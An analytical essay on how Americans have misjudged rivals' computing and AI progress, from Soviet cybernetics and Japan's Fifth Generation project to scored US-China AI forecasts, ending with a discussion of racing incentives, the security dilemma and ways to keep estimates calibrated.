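Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show how well a country uses its computers, so Americans judging a rival's computing have relied heavily on what the rival announced. In the 1960s and the 1980s, a foreign announcement persuaded some Americans that the United States was about to fall behind, and enough time has passed to judge both cases. Most forecasts about Chinese AI date from 2017 or later, and several are about dates still in the future.

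### Soviet cybernetics

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched cybernetics in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Soviet critics attacked it in the early 1950s as "a modish pseudo-science". After Stalin's death, Soviet scientists embraced it and stretched it to cover almost anything done with a computer. Their most ambitious proposal was a national network of computer centres that would collect economic data and use feedback to steer the whole economy. In 1961 the Communist Party wrote cybernetics into its programme.

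*The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), by the historian Slava Gerovitch, describes the American reaction to Soviet cybernetics. The CIA set up a special branch to study it. On 15 October 1962 the branch's head, John Ford, was briefing Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba broke up the meeting. Five days later, the presidential aide Arthur Schlesinger wrote to Kennedy that by 1970 the Soviet Union "may have a radically new production technology", with whole industries controlled by "self-teaching computers". He concluded that if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished".

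By 1970 the Soviet Union had no such system. The Moscow institute founded in 1963 to design it began with a few rooms and no computer. It got its first computer in 1967, a slow machine that it installed in a local high school, and its first network joined only two computers. All of Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. Soviet officials, who stood to lose power to computerised planning, delayed the reform until it was abandoned. The defence ministry was building its own network and refused to share it.

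Gerovitch thinks CIA analysts mistook the enthusiasm of Soviet scientists for government policy. In 1964 they reported that architects were already drawing up plans for the system's Moscow centre. But some of the agency's work was more careful than Schlesinger's letter. CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) describes Soviet progress as accelerating and counts more than 100 new computer centres, but describes work on the national network as "still at an early stage". The count was misleading, because a typical Soviet centre had one machine and no link to other centres. Another CIA report called artificial intelligence a "far out" field whose potential nobody could yet evaluate.

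President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to have a panel of experts look into the CIA's warning. One of them, the economist Kenneth Arrow, thought Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than what American companies already did for themselves. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who worked with the panel, later called the warning "a fairy story". He added that if the panel had endorsed it, American AI research would have had all the money it could use for years.

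From 1963 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, funded AI and interactive computing lavishly, and the network it built to connect its researchers grew into the internet. The false alarm may not have led to this. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the ARPA programme, had published his idea of linked computer centres in 1960, two years before Schlesinger's letter, and the experts had told the White House that there was no threat. Gerovitch argues that the scare drew officials' attention to work like Licklider's, which is plausible but hard to prove. The scare also linked cybernetics with communism, which made research under that name harder to fund.

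### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japan announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, and draw inferences. The government planned to spend about $450 million and expected companies to match or double that amount. Edward Feigenbaum, who led one of the main American AI groups, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published a book in 1983 warning about the project. In a magazine version, *The fifth generation* (1984), they wrote that even partial success would "vault" the Japanese "into a position of distant leadership" in the world's information business.

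The AI researcher John McCarthy was less impressed in his draft review of the book, *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He thought the Japanese would succeed in building computers with many processors working in parallel, because that was ordinary engineering. He doubted that they would make the machines intelligent in ten years, because that needed scientific discoveries, which nobody can schedule. When he visited the project, which then had about forty researchers, and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". He also complained that Western computer scientists were using "apocalyptic language" about the project to spur on their own governments.

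McCarthy was right on both counts. The project produced five models of parallel computer, one with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. American experts who saw its work in 1989 were impressed, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported, though the machine advanced AI less than they had expected. In June 1992 a New York Times article, reprinted by Watkins in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described the project as "fizzling to a close". The computer industry had moved in another direction, and the government was offering the software free. The project had, however, trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put the total investment at $417 million, less than the government's planned share alone, so the companies seem never to have added their part.

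American companies responded by forming a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, started the Strategic Computing programme and spent an extra $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, about 2.4 times the cost of the Japanese project. Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, traces the programme to better chips and President Reagan's military build-up as well as to the Japanese project. DARPA never got the machine intelligence it had promised. Roland still credits the programme with "remarkable technological successes", and DARPA carried the programme's strongest parts over into a new effort on high-performance computing.

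It is harder to say whether the billion dollars paid off. According to *Computer technology*, a review of Roland's book in Issues in Science and Technology, 90 per cent of the parallel computers built by Thinking Machines, the programme's showcase company, went to federal agencies or defence contractors, and the company went bankrupt. The reviewer found few civilian uses by 2003, but thought it misleading to call the programme a failure because such technologies take decades to mature.

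Japan and the United States missed the same target in the same decade, which suggests that machine intelligence was out of reach in the 1980s no matter who funded it. Feigenbaum and McCorduck therefore misjudged the technology more than they misjudged Japan. Garvey, a historian of Japan's Fifth Generation project, adds that there was never a plan to sell products from it, although American experts presented it as an economic threat. *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey 2020) compares the episode with today's contest between the United States and China.

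### What Eric Schmidt said in 2017

In July 2017 China published a national plan for AI. That November Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, summarised the plan at a CNAS conference, saying that China would be level with the United States by 2020, ahead by 2025 and dominant by 2030. This timetable made news, but Schmidt had added that the Chinese government "said that" (CNAS, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, 2017). When someone in the audience asked for his own view, he said he expected the American lead to last another five years, after which the two countries would "kind of be at the same level, possibly". He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then.

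The press report quoted the timetable and part of Eric Schmidt's own forecast, but its headline was *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (Defense One, 2017). A month later, CNAS's essay *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) said China had announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2025. The plan's date for reaching "world-leading levels" is 2030, in the translation quoted by Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Within five months, many American readers had come to understand China's goal for 2030 as a forecast for 2025 by Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company.

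For AI models, the timetable's first two dates were too early. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, and no Chinese laboratory had a language model of that size until 2021. In 2025 the best Chinese models were still months behind. Schmidt's own forecast was closer but also overestimated China. His five years ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a year later the best American model still led the best Chinese one by 17.5 points on a standard knowledge test. He was right that China would catch up quickly, but it did so later than he expected.

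### Graham Allison and the goal for 2030

In December 2019 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote in *The National Interest* that China was "on a trajectory to overtake the United States in the decade ahead". His essay, *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, was mainly about applying AI, and he thought the United States could still win if it mobilised. He had worked with an unnamed technology industry leader, almost certainly Eric Schmidt, who shares the byline on the 2020 version, *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?* (Allison and Schmidt, 2020). The Belfer Center's copy of that version includes the sentence about overtaking unchanged. The two men's warnings should therefore count as roughly one piece of evidence.

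The deadline has also moved later. A decade from the first essay ends in 2029, and from the second in 2030. *The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021), as quoted by the South China Morning Post, forecast that China would overtake the United States in several technologies "within the next decade", or by 2031.

Some of Allison's evidence has not held up. In 2018 Chinese start-ups received half of the venture capital invested in AI and American ones received 40%, but by 2024 American private investment in AI was nearly twelve times China's. He counted 219 Chinese machines and 116 American ones among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, but since 2022 the United States has added about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China. He also wrote that in AI "brainpower matters more than computing power", which was a reasonable view in 2019 but a poor guide once very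 large language models arrived.

The essay's conditional forecast was more accurate. Allison wrote that China would have the advantage if the 2020s were a decade of applying existing AI, and that the United States would have it if the decade brought breakthroughs. Large language models were such a breakthrough, and American companies led their development. He also expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors throughout the decade, and so far it has. He cited a forecast by the Allen Institute for AI that China would pass the United States by 2025 in the most-cited 1 per cent of AI papers. That date has passed, but judging the forecast fairly would require repeating the institute's count with the same method.

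Official American statements mostly describe what China wants. US intelligence agencies correctly reported in March 2026 that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal set in its 2017 plan. The plan calls for an AI industry worth a trillion yuan by that year, which an Obsolete article estimates at about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. A market forecast quoted in the same article puts the US industry at $224 billion in 2030, so China could meet its target and still have the smaller industry.

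A congressional commission went further in November 2024, when it recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Jacob Helberg, a commission member, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Obsolete searched the commission's 793-page report for support and found only a handful of mentions of general intelligence, all in the passages recommending that the United States race. Helberg could be right about China, but his claim is still an example of threat inflation because it went beyond the evidence the commission had published.

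### Years behind, then DeepSeek

Other people underrated China. According to the 2017 CNAS essay, some in the American military and Silicon Valley "scoffed" at the Chinese plan. The Belfer Center's 2021 report recalls an older belief that China was a land of "rule-bound rote learners" who could only imitate. In July 2026, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* said China had gone from "up to five years behind" to a few months behind, but it did not attribute the five-year estimate to anyone. Anyone who believed that estimate in 2023 or 2024 was badly wrong, because the actual lag averaged about seven months. With the fraction inverted for lags, the signed error is ln(7/60), or −2.1, which is almost as large as the American error over Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991.

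An estimate from November 2024 shows how a careful observer could go wrong. The physicist Steve Hsu had talked up Chinese science for years, but after meeting investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing, he said that China was not racing to build general intelligence. According to a summary of his remarks reprinted by Obsolete, the Chinese were confident that if anything important happened they could "catch up a few years later", and nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars on training one model. Two months later DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Beijing has still not pooled its laboratories' computing power, so Hsu may well have been right about its intentions. The mistake was to infer from a lack of government ambition that private laboratories would be years behind.

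Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, writes that "narratives" of American leadership "collapsed" when DeepSeek's R1 came out, and Nvidia's share price fell sharply. The gap between American and Chinese models changed much less than people's beliefs about it, because Chinese models had already been only months behind for two years. The surprise was that a laboratory under American chip controls had come so close for so little money. The controls did hurt DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the problem was never money but bans on shipments of advanced chips.

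### Sacks's three to six months, and Kimi K3

In mid-2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that since DeepSeek the United States was "only maybe three to six months ahead" of China in models, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. Measured against an average lag of seven months, his signed error is between +0.15 and +0.85, so he modestly overstated China's position, though the top of his range was nearly right. He was arguing against heavy regulation at the time, and a small lead helped his case. Within months the Commerce Secretary, who had chip controls to defend, described the same gap as large.

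Sacks also said that the American lead was larger at deeper layers of the technology. He put Nvidia about two years ahead of Huawei in chips, and Taiwan's TSMC several years ahead of its Chinese equivalent in making them.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused the next shock, on 16 July 2026. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages and apps, and in a broader ranking it finished ahead of the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* began, "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone," and contrasted the release with earlier estimates of a gap of six to twelve months. Newer American systems then restored some distance, as Axios had said they could, and by September Kimi K3 had slipped from third place to ninth, The Korea Times reported. Estimates of its lag ranged from one month to six, so the American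 lead had shrunk on some measures and hardly changed on others.

### The forecasts scored

| Made | Forecast or claim | Subject | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | China's plan, as Schmidt summarised it: level by 2020 | Models | No Chinese match for GPT-3 until 2021 | Overstated |
| 2017 | The same: ahead by 2025 | Models | Still months behind | Overstated |
| 2017 | The same: dominant by 2030 | Industry | Not yet due | Open |
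| 2017 | Schmidt's own view: possibly level by late 2022 | Models | Clearly behind at the end of 2023 | Overstated |
| 2019 | Allison: United States keeps its lead in advanced chips for a decade | Chips | Lead has held | Open, right so far |
| 2019–20 | Allison: China on course to overtake within a decade | Use of AI | Surveys conflict | Open until 2029–30 |
| Before 2025 | China up to five years behind | Models | About seven months | Understated |
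| 2024 | Hsu: China would catch up a few years later | Models | R1 close behind within two months | Understated |
| 2025 | Sacks: three to six months behind | Models | About seven months on average | Slightly overstated |
| 2025 | Sacks: Huawei two years behind Nvidia | Chips | Depends on the measure | Not scored |
| 2026 | Axios: American lead "gone" | Models | Third in July, ninth by September | Overstated |

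Five of the seven scored claims overstated China, but that is weak evidence of a general bias. Three of them come from one talk, and the list contains statements that journalists chose to quote, which favours dramatic ones. The two understatements are also larger than Sacks's overstatement.

All seven forecasts concern models, where tests quickly show whether a forecast was right. On chips, forecasters have mostly expected a lasting American lead and have been right so far, though they mean different things by "lead". Sacks was comparing the two companies' technology. Huawei is much further behind than "two years" suggests when measured by total output, as in the analysis that Anthropic cites in its scenarios.

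Allison based his case on the use of AI partly on consumer products. Tencent's payment service had 900 million Chinese users in 2019, while Apple's had 22 million American users, and a Chinese voice assistant had almost twice as many users as Siri. Those figures showed that Chinese consumers adopt new services fast, but a mobile payment needs very little AI. Fox Business reported that DeepSeek's chatbot had more than 20 million daily users in mid-2025 and that ChatGPT had six times as many. Allison never said how to measure "applying AI", so someone will have to choose a measure before 2029 for his forecast to be scored fairly.

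Forecasts of military AI are the weakest. In 2019 Allison called China a "full-spectrum peer" in national security uses of AI, but gave no figure that a later reader could check. His most concrete evidence was the drone maker DJI, which had 70 per cent of the world market and was the US Army's main supplier of commercial drones until 2017. DJI's success shows China's strength in making drones, but it is little evidence of how China's army uses AI.

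Sacks proposed a test for 2030. He said the United States will have won if 80 per cent of the world is using American AI technology by then, and will have lost if Huawei has 80 per cent of the market. Any result in between would leave the question open. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin made a shorter-term forecast, telling DW in July 2026 that an American AI bubble was ripe for correction within three to twelve months. If he is right, American spending on AI could fall, and the gap with China could narrow even if China made no progress.

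### How the story follows the release dates

Suppose American models improve steadily, and a Chinese laboratory releases a new model every six months that is four months behind on the day it comes out. By the day before the next release, China's best model is ten months behind, and the average lag is seven months. A journalist who writes on the release day will report four months, and one who writes just before the next release could fairly report ten, although neither country's pace has changed. Because new models make news, most stories appear soon after a release, when the lag is smallest, and understate the average lag by up to half the time between releases, which is three months here.

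American releases come in jumps too, which makes the headlines swing further. Rankings exaggerate the swings because they count models and ignore how far apart they are. Kimi K3 drops at least four places if four American companies each release a slightly better model. The United States produced 40 notable models in 2024 and China 15, according to the Stanford figures that Fox Business quotes, so a Chinese model will usually fall quickly after a high debut.

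Since DeepSeek released R1, Americans have heard that their lead had collapsed, that China was far behind, that the gap had effectively closed, that the gap was eight months, and that the lead was gone. China's lag changed much less than these claims did when it was measured the same way throughout. McCarthy described a similar pattern in 1983, writing that publicity about AI seemed to run in a seven-year cycle, in which every editor wanted a story and then suddenly tired of the subject. The current cycle lasts about as long as the interval between major model releases.

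### The gap in late 2026

In early December 2026 the best Chinese models were still six to seven months behind the best American ones, a gap close to the average since 2023. The American lead in chips was much larger, and nobody could yet say who was ahead in everyday or military use.

For China to catch up with the United States on AI models by the end of 2030, its lag would have to shrink by about a month and a half every year from now on. The lag has not shrunk steadily like that in the past three years, though a Chinese breakthrough in chipmaking or a deliberate American slowdown could start such a decline.

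## Planning for the worst while keeping the estimate accurate

A government that accepts an estimate of six or seven months still has to decide how to prepare in case it is wrong. Some American analysts and companies want policy to assume a strong China, because the United States might never recover a lost lead. Others think that assumption makes everyone less safe.

### The case for assuming a strong rival

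The argument for caution depends on whether a lead in AI can help the leader get further ahead. A laboratory with better models can use them for research and build the next models sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, says models can't yet build their successors without people but may be close to doing so. If a lead does grow this way, discovering too late that China was ahead would be far worse than preparing for a threat that never came.

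Anthropic gives the example of its Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing would have had first access to it. Anthropic also thinks a close race would push companies in both countries to skip safety work. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) predicts little cooperation from Beijing and warns that near-equal capabilities would start a race to the bottom in norms. It therefore calls for "decisive technical superiority". Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called advanced chips and the tools to make them the most important factor that the United States can control.

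People who accept this case disagree about how fast to develop AI. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to improve their models more slowly, and thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He wants tight chip controls partly to give America time for this.

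Slowing down may reduce America's lead less than that debate assumes. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power, not a few months' lead in research. ChinaTalk estimates that limits on American laboratories would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, since Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when American companies could not.

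### The case against

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin doubts that any lead would be decisive. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, and software is harder to guard than uranium. Armies are slow to adopt new models. Graylin says that approving a model for secret American military work can take over 12 months, and cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a model 20 months old. If such delays are typical, a six-month lead between laboratories may make no difference on the battlefield. He concedes that export controls could gain time in a war.

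Graylin estimated the gap at two to three months in spring 2026, well below CAISI's estimate of eight. A small gap supports his claim that chip controls have failed, so he has a reason to prefer a high estimate of China's strength even though he thinks Washington exaggerates the threat.

Other critics dispute claims about China's aims. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that American companies are mainly racing each other and use the prospect of Chinese general intelligence to resist regulation. They see no sign of a huge Chinese state project. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down, because how large a lead feels safe depends more on fear than on any benchmark. She also checks some of the claims behind that fear, including that Chinese researchers are leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers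 at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Fear of a rival can weaken safety rules. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Releases are public, so rumours about China shouldn't be enough to trigger this clause. The clause is evidence that rivalry can lower standards, but weaker evidence that exaggerated claims about a rival have done so. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues more broadly that countries which drop safety rules to stay ahead become less secure.

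The fear may also distort spending. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says the United States spends over a trillion dollars a year on AI while China spends 50 to 80 billion, and he attributes much of the difference to the idea of a race. But American companies also build data centres to serve paying customers, so not all of that money is a response to China.

### The security dilemma

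When one country arms to protect itself, its rival may feel less safe and arm too, which leaves both more threatened. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and Robert Jervis wrote the best-known account of it in 1978.

Suppose countries A and B each have 100 units of AI computing power, and each wants only to match the other. Neither can count the other's chips. Each country's median estimate of the other is correct, and its worst-case estimate is 30 per cent too high. If both build to the worst case, each has 130 units after a year. Each then sees that its rival has grown by 30 per cent, which seems to confirm its fears, and builds to the worst case again.

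| How the two countries plan | A after five years | B after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the median | 100 | 100 |
| A on the worst case, B on the median | 220 | 169 |
| Both on the worst case | 371 | 371 |

When both countries plan for the worst case, neither gains on the other, and both pay for nearly four times as much computing power. B can slow the race by planning for its median estimate, but B can't stop the race alone.

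Accurate estimates would not always prevent a race either. If country A insists on having twice country B's computing power and B insists on matching A, both will double theirs every two years even if each knows exactly what the other has. American policy aims for a lead, so some of the rivalry would continue even if both sides had perfect information.

AI makes the dilemma worse because its capabilities are hard to count. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) contrasts them with planes and missiles, and predicts that governments will disagree about who is ahead. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debate whether this period of uncertainty is more dangerous than the race itself.

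China's reaction to chip controls partly fits the pattern. In *Hyping supremacy of US chips is too narcissistic*, the Chinese state media outlet Global Times says successive restrictions have sped up the country's drive for self-reliance. But state media have a reason to call the controls futile, and Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories complain of severe chip shortages.

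Economists and game theorists have modelled the choice between racing and pausing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. In this model, a country that pauses alone always loses, so both countries cut safety work to the minimum. The formula leaves out accidents that harm both sides, which makes racing look better than it should. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes them, and assumes that a race to superintelligence carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

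The table uses that 15 per cent in a simpler game. The winner of a race gains 1 and the loser loses 1. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning. In a catastrophe, each country loses 10. The risk of catastrophe is the same whether one country races or both do.

| Average result for one country | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0 | −2.35 |
| It races | −0.65 | −1.5 |

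Each country's best choice is to do what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly concludes that racing is worthwhile only if the opponent races too. Graylin compares the choice to the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together. If the loss from a catastrophe were only 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

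In the game in the table, a country should race if it sees more than a 43 per cent chance that its rival will. National security officials tend to overestimate a statement's likelihood by about 5 percentage points because of how the question is worded. An official who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that China is racing might say 45 when asked, and so recommend a race she would otherwise oppose.

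### Evidence that would count

If leads compound, America's lead should grow as AI does more of the research. In late 2026 China's lag was still close to its seven-month average since 2023, even though America had a much larger stock of chips. This evidence favours the critics, but AI was doing little of the research for most of that period. A lag of 12 months or more at the end of 2027, measured on the same tests, would favour Anthropic's side.

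Even that result would be ambiguous, because Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026, and the new rules could widen the gap even if self-improvement doesn't compound. Comparing American companies with each other would help, since the controls don't limit their chips. If self-improvement compounds, the leading American laboratory should also pull away from the second and third. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that much depends on whether models keep improving predictably as companies add data and computing power.

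The strongest evidence that China intends to race would be Beijing pooling its laboratories' computing power, stopping top researchers from moving abroad, or ordering companies to keep their best models secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite modest government investment, researchers who still move between countries, and many open-weight models as reasons to doubt that a race is under way. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models closed. That could be a warning sign, though companies also close models to make money.

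Testing the claim that exaggeration reduces safety work requires records from inside companies. It would be good evidence if a laboratory had shortened a test because of a report about China that later proved false. Public speeches about the race are much weaker evidence, since a company may cite the race in Washington and still test its models properly.

### Ways to keep the estimate accurate

An agency can publish its central estimate and its planning assumption as separate, labelled figures. Dario Amodei did something close to this in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which called many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership "greatly overstated" but still argued for chip controls. Nobody seems to have tested this remedy in an experiment. The missile gap was still an election issue months after the Pentagon began giving probable figures, so agencies may have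 to separate the two figures early.

A range is useful only if it comes with a probability. An estimate of "four to sixteen months" could mean that the true figure has an 80 per cent chance of falling in that range, or that it is nearly certain to. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* also advises against asking only whether one particular thing is true. An agency could instead ask for the chances that China will be ahead, less than six months behind, or at least six months behind, and require them to add up to 100 per cent.

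Ranges are often too narrow. When officials in Friedman's survey gave a probability of 0 or 100 per cent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Wohlstetter checked 51 high-end forecasts, and 9 exceeded the actual Soviet force. If the forecasts had been 90th percentiles, about 46 should have exceeded it.

To find out which way its analysts' estimates are biased, an agency has to score their old forecasts. One study that Friedman cites scored 99 forecasts by American intelligence analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others, so an agency can't simply apply another agency's correction. American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted such scoring because they feared it would expose analysts to excessive criticism. Scoring forecasts that reach decades ahead is also slow, but Friedman found similar biases in judgements about present facts,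 which an agency can test in minutes. Scoring can do harm if analysts respond by making only easy forecasts.

Calibration training teaches people to match their confidence to their accuracy. Friedman gave 689 officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.274, against 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see the explanation. The training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained group's score and 0.250, the score for answering "50 per cent" every time. Greater caution accounted for 91 per cent of the improvement. Everyone took the survey straight after reading, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasts. Longer courses, including an hour of online training for volunteer forecasters, have also improved accuracy.

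The same training would probably hurt analysts who are already too cautious, such as the Canadians whom Mandel and Barnes studied. It also raises low probabilities, not just lowers high ones. An official who learns to put the chance of a secret Chinese breakthrough at 15 per cent instead of 5 has become more alarmed, and may also have become less accurate if such breakthroughs are very rare.

Rival teams and devil's advocates are supposed to find what the main team missed. How well they do this depends on who is chosen, as Team B showed in 1976. Research that Friedman reviews suggests that diverse groups can reduce individual errors, while like-minded groups can make them more extreme. People also discount someone who argues a view only because it is their job. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that real dissenters prompted more original thinking than people playing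 devil's advocate. An agency could appoint two panels with opposite leanings and score both.

Fixing the benchmarks in advance stops a tester from choosing them after seeing the results. Changing them midway makes results harder to compare over time. For example, Tom's Hardware noted that Chinese models did slightly worse on tests that Artificial Analysis had added. But fixed tests eventually stop working because developers train on them or their models approach full marks. A tester that needs new benchmarks can run the old and new lists side by side for a while. Suppose the lag was 8 months on the old tests last year and is 6 on the new ones now. If the old tests now give 7, one month of the change came from the models and one from the switch.

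Starting from base rates helps forecasters resist vivid stories. A forecaster asked whether China will catch up with the United States next year can begin with the lag since 2023, which has ranged from four to fourteen months. In the forecasting tournament that Mellers and colleagues ran, training that included the use of comparable cases improved accuracy. Choosing the cases is hard, because forecasters can find ones that support what they already believe about how long leads last. The American lead in atomic bombs lasted four years, but the United States had stealth aircraft in service in 1983 and China did not until 2017.

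A government can use agreed warning signs to decide when to change its mind. Suppose analysts see a 10 per cent chance that China is about to close the chip gap. They put the chance that a Chinese factory will sell advanced chips made with its own extreme-ultraviolet machines within a year at 60 per cent if China is about to close the gap, and 15 per cent if it is not. Such a sale should raise their estimate to about 31 per cent, a large change but far from proof. Watching more signs raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten independent signs each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is 40 per cent.

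### Policies that work either way

A good policy can still work if the estimate is wrong. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) describes eight possible worlds and looks for an American strategy that works across them. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, policymakers should pick a base case and stress-test their plans against more dangerous ones. They should also test against milder cases, because a policy that looks sound in every dangerous case may be wasteful if the danger is smaller than expected.

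Rhodium Group compared two American policies, given the uncertainty about Chinese chip production. One lets Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers. The other enforces strict controls on rentals, smuggling and chip sales. The table gives American computing power in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use.

| American policy | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows fast |
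|---|---|---|
| Managed access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls look robust because they give the United States a larger advantage in both columns, but this assumes that the controls don't affect how fast China's chip industry grows. Critics say they make it grow faster. If so, the choice is between managed access with slow growth and strict controls with fast growth, and the advantage is 5 times either way. The figures also leave out lost sales and Chinese retaliation. Rhodium Group considers it necessary under both policies to close off smuggling routes and unregulated rentals, so that is the safest first step.

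### A ministry with an eight-month estimate

Suppose a ministry in the leading country starts from CAISI's estimate that its rival is 8 months behind. Published estimates have varied widely, and *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, July 2026) reported that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. The ministry therefore gives a one in ten chance that the lag is under 4 months and a one in ten chance that it is over 16, using a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It publishes 8 months, with this range, as its estimate.

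The best American model can already break into the software that hospitals use, and the rival will be able to do the same once it catches up. The ministry judges that finishing the repairs a month late would be nine times as bad as finishing a month early. The danger is now at the low end of the range, so the quantile formula gives a deadline of 4 months. The ministry publishes the 4 months as a planning assumption and explains why it chose that figure. The repairs would also protect hospitals from criminals, so little would be lost if the rival turned out to be 16 months behind.

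For a programme to train network defenders, the ministry thinks being early is as bad as being late, so it plans on 8 months.

A company then asks to skip a two-month safety test because the rival might overtake it. On the ministry's curve, the chance that the lag is under two months is about 0.5 per cent. The ministry could raise this to 5 per cent to allow for a secret model that public tests have missed. It should still keep the test unless losing the lead would be about 20 times as bad as the harm the test is expected to prevent. The company can also continue its research during the test, so the real risk of being overtaken is smaller.

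Next, a new Chinese model appears to be 4 months behind. If that measurement is about as uncertain as the ministry's estimate and independent of it, the ministry should move its median to about 5.7 months. Its one-in-ten worst case falls only from 4 months to about 3.5, because the extra evidence also narrows the range. The hospital deadline moves by about two weeks.

Even that may lower the median too much. If the laboratory releases a model every six months and is 4 months behind on release day, it is about 7 months behind on average, and the ministry's median should fall only to about 7.5 months.
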